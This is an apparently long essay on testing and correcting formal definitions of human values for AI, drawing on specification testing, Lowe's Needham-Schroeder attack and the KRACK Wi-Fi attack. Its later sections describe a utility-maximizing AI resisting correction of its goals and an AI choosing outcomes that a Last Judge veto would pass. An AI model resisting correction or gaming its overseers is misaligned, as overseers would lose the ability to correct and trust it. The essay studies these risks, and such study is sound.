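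This couldn't be the whole answer, because the simulated people would eventually have to consider the AI to control it. The participants then separated two kinds of influence. The AI is supposed to affect the final score, since its job is to raise it, but it should not affect the people who decide how to calculate the score. Those people might relax this rule later, once they understood the theory well enough to do so safely, though they would have to judge for themselves when they had reached that point. The discussion ended with the participants closer to agreement and with a clearer design.

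A later review of the same proposal went less well. A reader announced a new argument against it but wouldn't describe the argument in public, because it drew on a topic the forum had banned. According to the reader, Christiano agreed in private that the argument was serious. Someone else had thought of the same argument while reading the original proposal, but had assumed Christiano already knew. The reader suggested that somebody might have found the problem earlier if more people had understood the banned topic. The process De Millo and colleagues describe depends on people telling each other what they notice, even when it seems obvious.

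### A review that stalled

Ku's program uses models of people's brains to work out what those people want. One reader doubted that a brain alone contains enough information for this, and gave the example of a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes a switch. The thermostat seems to aim at warming the room if the switch controls a heater, and at cooling it if the switch controls an air conditioner, but you can't tell which from the strip and the switch alone.

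The reader thought that people were similar. But two people could have nearly identical brains while one has electrodes stimulating her pleasure centers and the other gathers food and raises children as our distant ancestors did. A newly built AI might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if it met the first person, or nutritious food or healthy babies if it met the second. On this view, what people want depends on how their brains interact with their surroundings.

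Ku replied that people refer to outside things by reasoning about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning takes place in the brain. The rule that connects a thought to what it refers to does not depend on the world, though the thing referred to does. She suspected that the reader was relying on the rival, causal theory of reference.

The reader denied this and said the real disagreement was elsewhere. A being with complete knowledge of the particles in someone's brain could predict which button she would press without mentioning her beliefs or desires. Ku attributes a desire to a brain when doing so explains the brain better, but this being would not need such explanations. The reader asked who the explanation was supposed to be better for, and wanted an AI to model people by their own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire.

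By this point, they were discussing what makes any account of a mind correct. More facts about thermostats or brains wouldn't have helped, because they could agree on every fact and still disagree about what the two people wanted. Changing the program to take more account of people's surroundings would repair it if the reader was right, but could introduce an error if Ku was right. The dispute about which changes of mind are distortions had stalled in a similar way.

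The worry about influence was easier to handle because everyone agreed on what the design had to avoid. Christiano wanted a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, and a goal that rewards the AI for manipulating the people who define it clearly fails that test. Readers could trace how the influence would reach the simulated person and see which connection to cut, without agreeing on what values are. Ku wanted to describe people's values in the philosophically correct way. That aim couldn't settle the dispute about brains, because the dispute was about which description is correct. When her aim did settle a question, she accepted the criticism immediately, such as when a reader noticed that her ranking left out gambles.

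An objection can also be too vague to classify. One early reader called Christiano's approach superficial and baroque because it passed a hard problem to imaginary people on imaginary computers instead of solving it. Another asked for something more precise than "it's wacky". Christiano later moved away from the design, partly because it was so abstract, so the first reader's discomfort may have been partly justified. It makes sense to ask every reviewer for a case the definition gets wrong and the answer it should have given, but also to record objections that nobody can yet put in that form.

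## Running the definition on test cases

A reviewer writes a test by naming a case and the answer the definition should have given. Programmers run thousands of tests on ordinary software, and they can also test a specification. But a specification doesn't produce outputs, so the tester has to supply both an input and an output and check whether the specification allows the pair.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of test. Suppose a program has to find the most frequent number in a non-empty list.

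- The specification should accept a right output, such as 2 for the list 1, 2, 2.
- It should reject a wrong output for a valid input, such as 1 for the same list.
- Its precondition should reject an invalid input, such as the empty list.

Tests with wrong outputs expose missing conditions. For example, if a specification asks for the most frequent number in a list but has no rule for ties, it accepts either answer for the list 1, 2, where each number occurs once, even if the user wanted a particular one.

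Ye and colleagues run a reference program, which serves as the test oracle, to get the right outputs, and then alter those outputs to get wrong ones. Silva and colleagues searched for two permitted outputs, which needed no such oracle but couldn't show which output was right.

### An incomplete specification that experts called strong

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns these tests into a score. The specification must first accept every right output. Lahiri then alters each right output in up to five ways and calculates

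completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

One specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written it, and the experts who assembled the test set had labeled it strong. It required that every number in the result occur in both lists and that no number occur twice in the result.

For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right output is 4, 5, and the specification accepts it. It rejects the altered output 6, because 6 isn't in the second list. But it also accepts 4 alone and 5 alone. The specification excludes wrong numbers but doesn't require all the right ones, so even an empty list would pass. Its completeness score was 0.6.

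The repair is to replace "if" with "if and only if". The original condition said that, for lists *a* and *b*,

*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*.

With ⇔ in place of ⇒, every shared number has to appear.

The tests found this error because some alterations removed a number. If Lahiri had only added numbers missing from one of the lists, the specification would have rejected every altered output and looked complete. *Intent Formalization* therefore calls for alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

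Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the test set's 153 specifications. Its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels, but the tool found at least two more specifications that were labeled "strong" and were actually too weak. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result. For the list 1, 4, 6, the correct result is 5, but 1,000 would also pass.

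Some of the tests were wrong too. One gave the cube of 5 as 25, because somebody had miscopied 125. The specification rejected this answer, and anyone could multiply to confirm that the specification was right. If a test conflicted with a definition of human values, no similar calculation could show which was wrong.

### Asking people to judge proposed tests

Often nobody has written down the right outputs, and the person who wants the program has to provide them. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present TiCoder, a tool for collecting them. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests from the user's request. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time, asks whether the test is right, and discards the programs that are inconsistent with the user's answer.

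The tool chooses tests on which the candidates disagree most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

A test that every program passes scores 0, because approving it would eliminate nothing.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder on 15 programmers, some from industry and some PhD students. Each did three short tasks, looking for a correct program among up to five suggestions. They succeeded about 40 percent of the time without TiCoder and 84 percent when they approved or rejected proposed tests. In another version, they had to supply the expected output themselves and succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. All three percentages are rough because so few people took part.

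One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer approved it, but when the tool hid it, half of the participants said 3. People can evidently recognize a right answer they would not have produced. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

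Someone comparing definitions of human values could choose tests as TiCoder does, by showing people the cases on which the definitions disagree. But these would often be cases like the parents', where people's present answers are least reliable.

People may also approve a claim about their own values too easily. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Someone who approves a value definition's verdict and gives good reasons for it may likewise have made up those reasons afterward. It would be safer to ask for the person's own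 verdict first, although the missing-number task shows that this has a drawback too.

### Errors in verified software

Tests also find errors in specifications for large systems that engineers have already verified. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues used three methods to examine six such systems and found ten specification errors, which the systems' developers confirmed.

The simplest check automatically tests whether the postcondition mentions the input and restricts every part of the output. A sorting specification that only requires ordered output fails because its postcondition never mentions the input. This check led to the discovery of five of the ten errors. Two of those were in an Amazon encryption library, whose specification would have accepted a program that turned every message into a single zero byte.

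In the second method, a tester writes down an expectation and uses the verifier to try to prove it. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. If the verifier can't prove that it does, the tester uses it to try to prove that the specification accepts this wrong output. If that proof succeeds, the specification has an error.

This method uncovered three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. One error kept dishonest computers from doing certain things that real attackers could do, and the other two allowed messages that should have been impossible. The errors had hidden one another, so when Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first, the proof that the protocol was safe stopped working.

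A value definition could contain errors that offset each other. Suppose it gives too much weight to people's present prejudices and also lets their values drift too far during simulated reflection. The first error would limit the drift, so correcting it alone could make the results worse.

The third method is mutation, in which Goldweber and colleagues make small changes to the specification, look for those that make it stricter in some respect, and check whether the old proof still works. If it does, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person has to decide whether the original was too loose. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that "human intuition is always the final oracle". The old proof still worked for 61 changes, 13 of which reflected freedom that the specification was supposed to allow. The others included the clues to the last two errors, one of which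 would have let a verified file server answer certain requests only with error messages.

Mutation can also show what a set of tests leaves unchecked. If someone deletes the clause of a value definition that discounts distortions and every test still passes, the tests don't check that clause.

### Right for small cases and wrong for large ones

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software together with proofs about it. One component implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and one routine always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size.

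The prover had confirmed every claim about the routine, but those claims only ruled out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Nobody had proved that the routine encoded messages correctly. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results, exposed the mistake. The routine passed the tests for the smallest size and failed those for the larger ones.

Tests of a value definition could mislead in the same way if they only cover small idealizations. A definition might correctly predict what Fred will choose once he learns which box holds the diamond. That gives little reason to trust its account of what he would want after a thousand years of reflection, and there is no published answer to check that account against.

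In another of Philipp's examples, an agent swapped two values while deriving an encryption key. The program connected normally to OpenSSH, which is widely used and was written by other people, but the first encrypted message failed. A program can therefore be tested against an independent version instead of a list of right answers.

Independent formal versions of an informal text often disagree, however. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one language model turn the eligibility rules for clinical trials into formal conditions. A second model read the same rules separately and wrote a program that was supposed to meet those conditions. Even when the same model filled both roles, the two versions agreed for only 59.3 percent of the 91 documents that allowed a comparison, and they contradicted each other for 26.4 percent. Some disagreement was to be expected, because one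 role called for a literal reading and the other for an interpretation of what the doctors meant. When two different models were paired, one apparent agreement was meaningless because the second model's program simply called the first model's conditions.

When two versions of a clinical trial's rules conflict, someone can check the original text or ask the doctors who wrote it, but people comparing definitions of human values may have no similar source to consult.

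### Computing an answer and judging it

Anyone who wants to run a value definition on test cases faces two obstacles, the first of which is computation. Since nobody can run Ku's whole program, her automated tests cover only about 42 percent of its procedures, mostly the easier ones with simple inputs. She began writing the tests when she could no longer find even technical gaps by reading and thinking, and they uncovered more bugs, most of them minor.

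Ku expects the bugs in the untested parts to be minor as well. This may be too optimistic, because the untested procedures are generally the harder ones. A procedure also counts as tested in the 42 percent figure even if its test covers only one simple input, so the tests wouldn't necessarily find 42 percent of the bugs.

She thinks better tools for replacing parts of the program with stand-ins would help a lot. For example, a tester could replace the uncomputable step, Kolmogorov complexity, with a function that scores two readings of the woman with the orange juice. It might return 100 for "she wants juice" and 900 for "she wants to make these exact arm movements". If the rest of the program chose the arm movements, the tester would have found a bug, perhaps a reversed comparison. The test wouldn't show whether compression is a good guide to what people want.

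The second obstacle would remain even on a computer of unlimited speed. Suppose Ku's program finished running, and its utility function ranked a world where parents don't favor their own children higher than a world where they do. The testers would have an output, but they would still need a test oracle, a way to determine whether that output was right.

Conversely, people can sometimes judge a definition without running it, as Cederborg did with the lottery.

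### A dispute between a tester and a theorist

In an online discussion in 2010, a commenter who had worked in software testing suggested that an AI should learn people's values by questioning them over a long training period. Another commenter pointed to a proposal to read the values from brain scans instead. The tester asked how anyone would know whether the scans worked. If the AI reported that he really wanted to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denied it, the denial could mean either that the AI had a bug or that he was wrong about what he wanted. He wouldn't trust such an AI without decades of experience showing that scans did better than introspection.

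The other commenter thought this was the wrong way to establish correctness. In their view, people should make the AI correct on strong theoretical grounds and use tests only to check the theory's assumptions where possible. The tester replied that whether a scan reads a brain properly is a question for neuroscience and quality control, and has nothing to do with philosophy.

The tester then worked out a stronger version of his opponent's position. People might be able to specify what a good scientist does and prove that the AI meets the specification. The AI could then design the scanner and calibrate its models of the brain by experiment, and people would only have to spot-check its findings. He called this "actually a pretty good argument". His opponent said it was much closer, but that "scientist" was probably the wrong word. The opponent also admitted having no idea what kind of system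 could play the role.

Relying on theory can be reasonable. Nobody has visited the center of the sun, but physicists trust their account of it because the same laws pass tests on Earth. Similarly, correct predictions of how people respond to new facts would support a value definition's account of what they believe and want now. But some clauses, such as the rule for weighing a person's possible continuations after centuries of thought, make no difference to anything people can observe. Spot checks would leave such a clause untested, just as the tests for FrodoKEM's smallest size didn't reveal the mistake in the larger sizes.

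The proof that the AI is a good scientist would also depend on a specification of good science, which people would have to validate. Even a correct specification would cover how to learn facts about brains, but it might not cover which changes of mind are improvements.

### Toy agents with known goals

One possible substitute for the missing test oracle is a tiny artificial agent. Its designer wrote its goals, so there is an answer key.

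Toy agents could test how a definition handles the gambler who bets on red after a run of black. Imagine two agents that can bet one dollar at even odds, on a wheel where red and black are equally likely. The first wants only money, but wrongly believes that red now has a 70 percent chance. By its own estimate, the bet is worth

0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40.

The second agent knows that the chance is 50 percent, but its designer has given it a liking for betting on red after a run of black, worth 40 cents to it each time. The bet is worth

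0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 + $0.40 = $0.40.

Both agents take the bet. A correct value definition should attribute a mistake to the first agent and a taste to the second, and their other choices are enough to tell them apart. If the stake rises to ten dollars, the bet is worth $4.00 to the first agent and still only $0.40 to the second. If Ku's program, run with some approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, attributed a taste for red to both agents, it would be treating the first agent's mistake as a value, perhaps because it gives too much weight to charity. A tester could find this error without making a moral judgment.

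The agents would have to be very small. Even an agent with only three sensory channels, each on or off, can receive eight different inputs at a single moment, and 8¹⁰, or about a billion, different sequences of inputs over ten moments.

Toy agents could also expose some errors in the idealization step. A designer could give an agent the rule that it should drop any liking based on a false belief, then check that the program drops those likings and no others. But the test couldn't show whether the rule is a good one. A program could pass the same kind of test by perfectly following the rules that someone raised in a cult has for changing her mind.

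Another weakness is that people may not resemble the toy agents. A designer who thinks that desires are brain states will build agents whose desires are states of their artificial brains, and Ku's program might read them correctly. The reader who raised the thermostat example thinks that desires depend partly on a person's surroundings, and would write a different answer key. Philipp similarly warns that AI agents that write both the code and its tests can put the same wrong assumption into both.

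### Thought experiments

Other tests rely on verdicts that nearly everyone shares. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable "Golem Genie" that asks for a set of moral principles and then enforces them literally throughout the universe, forever. They invite readers to test any moral theory by asking what the genie would do with it.

Suppose the genie's instructions are to minimize human suffering. If *S*(*x*) is the total suffering in a world *x*, the genie maximizes

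*U*(*x*) = −*S*(*x*).

Any world in which somebody suffers has a negative score. A world without people scores 0, and no world can score higher, so the genie could get the best possible score by killing everyone painlessly. Almost nobody would accept this, so the definition is wrong, and we can discover that without a computer. Thought experiments are good at catching formulas that leave out something people would never give up.

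Test cases are harder to apply to a procedure like Christiano's, because nobody can work out what the simulated person would conclude. A tester can still ask whether the definition rules out a terrible result. Christiano's 2012 design doesn't, since a simulated person who had gone mad could choose human extinction. This test can find a possible failure but can't show how likely it is. Adding a clause that forbids extinction would let the definition pass, but a mad person could still choose a future where everyone is alive but permanently sedated.

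Thought experiments on which nearly everyone agrees also can't reveal a definition's errors on disputed questions. A definition could reject every horrible future and still be wrong about the parents. A shared verdict doesn't always settle the matter, either. Muehlhauser and Helm expect the genie, if told to maximize pleasure, to fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience. They take most people's dislike of this future as a sign that pleasure isn't all we value. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could reply that the dislike is a prejudice.

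### Past moral changes

History might supply some answers that don't depend on a definition's author. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, one advantage of extrapolating people's values is that it allows moral progress instead of freezing the values of the day. If so, a good definition applied to people in the past should predict some of the progress that followed. Past moral changes could therefore be used to test a definition, much as machine learning researchers often test a finished model on data they held back.

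One test case is an English merchant in 1780 who invests in the slave trade. He believes that enslaved people are content, and accepts that nobody should do to others what he would hate to suffer himself. A tester gives the definition the merchant's beliefs and principles, along with accurate information about life on plantations. The definition should imply that the merchant, on reflection, would oppose slavery. If it leaves his opinion unchanged, it probably gives too much weight to preserving people's existing values. It should also rule out an altered answer, such as that the merchant would invest more once he learned how profitable the trade was.

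This test has three weaknesses. Nobody has a model of the merchant's brain, so historians would have to infer his principles from letters and account books, and they might choose principles that lead to the answer they expect. Everyone who writes a value definition also knows that later generations condemned slavery, so the answer isn't really hidden from them. Finally, slave revolts, religious movements and economic interests also helped end slavery, so a definition of what people would conclude on reflection may be right even where it fails to predict what happened.

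The examples may also share a misleading feature. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat an often-told story about an army that trained a neural network to recognize tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

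Many of the best-known moral changes, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women, extended equal concern or equal rights to more people. A definition that always recommends more equal concern would predict all of these changes. It would also imply that parents should stop favoring their own children, and its success with the historical cases wouldn't show whether that implication is right or whether the definition only matches the direction of past changes.

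The test would be harder to pass by accident if it included changes of mind that people later regretted. In the early twentieth century, many educated people came to support the forced sterilization of those they considered unfit, often claiming scientific support. A definition that counts every change of mind among educated people as an improvement would endorse this one. But even many such cases can't reveal a moral mistake that nearly everyone makes today, because the people who write the answer key would mark it as correct.

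## Correcting errors found after release

Testing misses some errors, so engineers also rely on fixing software after its release. Errors in cryptographic protocols are often found then. A cryptographic protocol is a sequence of messages that two parties exchange to set up secure communication, and its specification states what the exchange should guarantee and what an attacker can do. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), Burrows, Abadi and Needham analyzed four published protocols in detail and found security weaknesses in three. One was a draft international standard that let the recipient skip checking the date on a message, so an attacker could resend an old message and impersonate its author.

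### A protocol that trusted its users

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that person can read. A simplified version of the protocol has three steps.

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number *a*, encrypted for Bob.
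2. Bob sends back *a* and a new random number *b* of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back *b*, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Alice gets *a* back, she concludes that she has reached him. Bob concludes the same about Alice when he gets *b* back.

Burrows and colleagues, including Needham himself, derived this result in a formal logic. They pointed out that an attacker might replay an old public key, but did not try to cover dishonest participants.

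Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes an attack by such a participant. He found it with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviors for one that violates the specification. The attacker, here called Charlie, is a legitimate user of the network. Suppose Alice starts the protocol with Charlie.

1. Charlie decrypts Alice's name and *a*, encrypts them again for Bob, and sends them on.
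2. Bob thinks Alice has contacted him and replies with *a* and *b*, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this reply, so he passes it to her.
3. Alice is expecting *a* back from Charlie. She decrypts the message and sends him *b*.
4. Charlie sends *b* to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Lowe repaired the protocol by including Bob's name in the second message. Alice would then see "Bob" where she expected "Charlie" and stop. The model checker found no attack on the corrected protocol when one Alice and one Bob each took part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Nobody has a similar proof that a value definition that works for small idealizations also works for large ones.

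According to Lowe, the protocol had been public for 17 years before anyone broke it, but not everyone agreed that it contained an error. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham and other senior researchers were "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper had assumed an attacker who controls the network but isn't one of its users, and under that assumption Lowe's attack is impossible. A threat model that other researchers published five years later introduced the idea that the attacker may also be a user. Paulson says almost nobody noticed that the original paper had assumed a weaker attacker.

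Even so, both sides could follow the attack step by step and see which message to change. The repair also did no harm if Needham was right, since adding a name to the message makes no difference among honest users. Repairs to a value definition are often riskier, as the dispute about people's surroundings in Ku's program showed.

### A key installed twice

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up a new secret key. It then encrypts data using the key and a packet number, which goes up by one with each packet.

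Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), found a way to make devices repeat packet numbers. If the access point doesn't receive the last of the four messages, it resends the third in case the first copy was lost. An attacker can cause this by blocking the last message. When the second copy arrives, a vulnerable device reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number.

Encryption combines the bits of a message *m* with a stream of bits *s*, which depends on the key and the packet number. The encrypted message is *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the device uses the same stream for two messages, then

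*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

An attacker who can guess the first message can therefore work out the second without ever learning the key.

The attack didn't contradict anything researchers had proved. In slides for the Wi-Fi Alliance, Vanhoef (2017) dates the security proof for the four-message handshake to 2005 and explains that it showed the key stays secret, and the key did stay secret. A separate proof covered the encryption, assuming that packet numbers don't repeat under the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent such repeats. As Vanhoef (2018) told a security conference, "The combination was not proven secure!" The handshake was 14 years old when the attack appeared.

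People had little reason to dispute that this was an error. WPA2 is supposed to keep Wi-Fi traffic private, and *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, an article by the formal methods company Galois, describes the result as a total loss of that privacy. Researchers later built a formal model in which attackers can exploit repeated packet numbers. They used it to reproduce the attack and to prove that some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested were sufficient.

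Paulson had a similar experience with one of his own proofs. He had verified a protocol on the assumption that it used proper encryption, but the real design used a simpler operation to get around American export rules. That operation let any participant who cheated obtain every key handed out in the same run. A value definition could fail the same way. Even if someone showed that Ku's program reads individual brains correctly and that its voting rule is fair, the two together could give a bad result if the first step produces rankings that the second wasn't designed for.

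### What made correction possible

In both cases, somebody could demonstrate the harm. Researchers found these errors by attacking the designs. Waiting for victims to complain might have taken longer, since people don't usually notice that a stranger has read their messages. A demonstration also helps to weed out false alarms. Paulson describes a student's "attack" that put random data in a field meant for the time. The data would have had the wrong length and failed the recipient's check, but the attack was still in a database that researchers use to evaluate their tools. People could check whether the attack was real by working out what the recipient's computer would do.

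People could also change the system. Lowe's repair added one name to one message, and manufacturers could send Wi-Fi devices an update that stopped them from resetting the packet number.

The losses were also small enough for society as a whole to survive. The correction to the English breast-screening programme came too late for some women but helped others. Correcting an error late can leave lasting harm even when nobody dies. The first electronic car keys sent the same secret code every time, so a thief could record it and play it back. Manufacturers later used a new random number each time, but Needham told Paulson that the damage was already done, because criminals had taken up stealing cars that way and would keep looking for new methods.

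### An AI that already has its definition

All three conditions can hold for a value definition if the AI using it is weak enough. Suppose the AI only suggests how to divide household chores. If it ignores that one person hates ironing, the family will notice and can correct the AI or switch it off. A much more capable AI that acts on the definition could undermine each condition.

An AI built to maximize a formal definition of human values might resist correction. Yudkowsky says that an AI maximizing a fixed utility function wouldn't let anyone tamper with that function. Suppose the definition leaves out liberty, and by that definition the future is worth 100 if the AI continues as it is and 20 if people add liberty to its goals. The AI would then give up anything worth less than 80 to stop them. Even if it understood that its makers had meant to include liberty, it would have no reason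 to cooperate. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that people have successfully designed to accept correction, but the definition alone no longer determines what such an AI does.

A fast AI could also finish before people had noticed an error. In an online discussion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), one commenter compared it to automatic steering in a car going 250 miles an hour, where the passengers may or may not trust the steering but can't usefully grab the wheel.

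Some harms would be obvious, but no one would survive to correct the error, as when the Golem Genie ends all suffering by killing everyone. Other harms might not be recognized as mistakes, even by later generations, such as the AI persuading parents to stop favoring their children. If parents complained, the AI's defenders could answer that the definition was meant to override such objections.

Yudkowsky proposed that if people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. This safeguard would not catch a definition that gives a clear but wrong answer.

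### The Last Judge

Another of Yudkowsky's proposals is to check the result before it becomes irreversible. The programmers would appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. This person would look at the predicted outcome of running the AI and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the plan would need a Last Judge, and thought setting one up safely would be difficult.

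He limited the judge to one bit because he thought that programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He asks readers to imagine that the AI's programmers hold values the readers find appalling. Most readers would want those programmers to consult all of humanity, not keep changing the design until it produced the future the programmers preferred.

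Repeated vetoes can amount to steering, however. If the programmers can reject a result and try another definition, then choosing among *n* attempts gives them

log₂ *n*

bits of influence. Three attempts give about 1.6 bits, which Yudkowsky thought acceptable, and sixteen give 4. He advised being extremely reluctant to go that far, and thought that anyone whose first attempt failed should rethink the whole strategy before trying again.

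He later considered giving a similar veto to the combined extrapolated wishes of his institute's donors. He noted that the main process would then need another change to keep it from aiming for a result just good enough to avoid the veto. An AI that could predict what the judge would accept could choose whichever acceptable outcome scored highest on a faulty definition. If the judge was likely to overlook that outcome's worst feature, approval would be weak evidence that the outcome was good.

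### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg argues that a Last Judge doesn't make it any less urgent to find out which definitions are dangerous. This off switch might fail because of a bug. Reckless people might remove it because they can't find anything wrong with their definition. More careful people might disable it after it stops the AI several times, especially if they think the switch is broken and fear that a rival will launch something worse.

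His main argument concerns a switch that works as designed. He considers a version in which the judge is an extrapolated person, the mind that results from idealizing somebody. Suppose the programmers want to extrapolate Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. Their procedure uses details of Steve's neurons to produce a highly intelligent mind, but its starting point wasn't really Steve. This mind knows it didn't come from a human, and it feels so uncomfortable about interfering in human affairs that it approves whatever the programmers propose. Steve wouldn't object, because he doesn't understand the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object either.

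Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it could make matters worse. If the procedure and the value definition rest on the same false assumption, a judge that understood the problem would reject both. The requirement rules out that judge and favors one that doesn't see the problem.

Cederborg doesn't oppose an off switch. He compares it to a seat belt, which makes a sensible driver safer but could be deadly for someone who thinks it protects against everything, and to brakes, which might prevent a crash and so let the driver reach a place where something worse happens. Similarly, a judge who reliably caught technical failures could help programmers carry out a terrible definition exactly as written.

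One reply is to appoint a living person as the judge. Yudkowsky originally proposed someone chosen for their character, so the story about Steve's neurons doesn't apply directly. A living judge doesn't depend on the extrapolation procedure and could notice a horrifying result that an extrapolated judge had been built to accept. But the judge would still rely on the AI's prediction of the outcome, and might not understand it. Cederborg's points about broken switches, impatient programmers and false confidence still apply.

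His argument shows that people shouldn't launch an AI with a definition they would otherwise reject just because somebody can stop it, but not that a veto is useless. Studying definitions in advance would make the veto more useful, because a judge who has been told what kinds of error to look for should do better.

### Definitions that revise themselves

Ku hopes that her program's theory could correct itself if it was adequate to begin with. Yudkowsky meant the first version of CEV to find its own replacement. He saw this as a built-in escape hatch, because the rules would change now if people would predictably be horrified later.

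Arithmetic shows how such a procedure can succeed or fail. Suppose someone wants the positive number whose square is 4. She starts with a guess *x* and keeps replacing it with

(*x* + 4/*x*) / 2.

Starting from 1, she gets 2.5, then 2.05, then about 2.0006, approaching 2. The procedure will correct a positive first guess even if it is far off. But if she starts from −1, the same steps lead to −2, and more steps won't change the sign. If she had copied the rule wrongly, with 5 in place of 4, every positive guess would lead to about 2.236.

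Ku requires the initial theory to be adequate, which rules out starting points that lead to the wrong answer, but people would need to know what counts as adequate. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might settle on different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and found this acceptable if all the endpoints were good places to live. People can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but they have no similar way to check whether a value definition has settled in the right place.

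A single clause can also block later corrections. Yudkowsky's first rules for CEV required broad agreement before the AI took major action. Two days after writing them, he realized that they could also make the rules too hard to replace, because replacing them would require broad agreement too. He decided that the initial process should avoid steps it couldn't undo.

The escape hatch also depends on the AI's prediction of what would horrify people. If the definition treats an objection as a bias, the predicted people may never raise it, and in that case nothing will trigger a correction.

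### Giving advice or leaving people in charge

Using the definition only for advice would restore much of what makes correction possible in software. If the advice were that parents should stop favoring their children, people could ask for the reasoning, let a few willing families try it, and refuse to go further. An error would affect those few families first, and people could change the definition before anyone relied on it again.

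Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. But he didn't want CEV to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he thought people should invent their own philosophies. He also worried about a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous but grants it when he insists, because leaving people in charge lets them make fatal mistakes.

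Advice from a very capable AI might also become hard to refuse. People who had followed a hundred good recommendations would probably follow the next one without much thought, and a persuasive explanation could convince them to accept a mistaken one.

A stronger arrangement would let the AI act but give people the power to stop or change it at any time. One participant in the online discussion disliked CEV because its designers would perfect it and then impose it, without feedback from the people it affected. Someone replied that feedback is only information, most of which the AI could predict. That may be true if the AI's model of people is right, but if the model is wrong, the predicted feedback would repeat a mistake that actual feedback could reveal. The person who replied did accept that some decisions should wait for people to make them, because making them matters in itself.

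Waiting also has drawbacks. Another participant didn't want to die of old age while an AI that could prevent it waited for humanity to agree. He soon withdrew the example because nearly everyone would approve of keeping people alive during the discussion, but he suspected that other choices would be harder to postpone.

### When the veto is wrong

A veto by present people brings back an external check, but it also brings back the judgments that the idealization was supposed to improve.

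Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans in 1800 their country in 2000. Many would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery. Interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists, who might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led to that. A Last Judge from 1800 might well have vetoed that future. Yudkowsky expects that something about any good distant future would horrify people today, because that future will have improved on their values.

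But a Last Judge's horror can also be a correct warning. Suppose an AI extrapolates each infant separately and concludes that infants don't want to become ordinary human beings. It turns them into a strange new kind of mind, and the Last Judge sees the parents weeping and reads sophisticated philosophical justifications for what happened. Yudkowsky thought this outcome was wrong, but admitted that a later civilization might disagree and that he wouldn't answer ten such questions without a mistake.

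How cautious the judge should be depends on what a veto would lead to. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, a bad one −10, and a veto 0. If *p* is the probability that the outcome is good, the judge should approve when

*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Now suppose that after a veto somebody else will probably launch a more dangerous AI, which makes the veto worth −5. The judge should then approve when *p* is above 5/11, or about 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the pressure of a race could lead a careful judge to accept an outcome that would otherwise be far too risky. Yudkowsky, who expected other projects to build dangerous AI, thought it might be better to carry on after several failed attempts than to give up.

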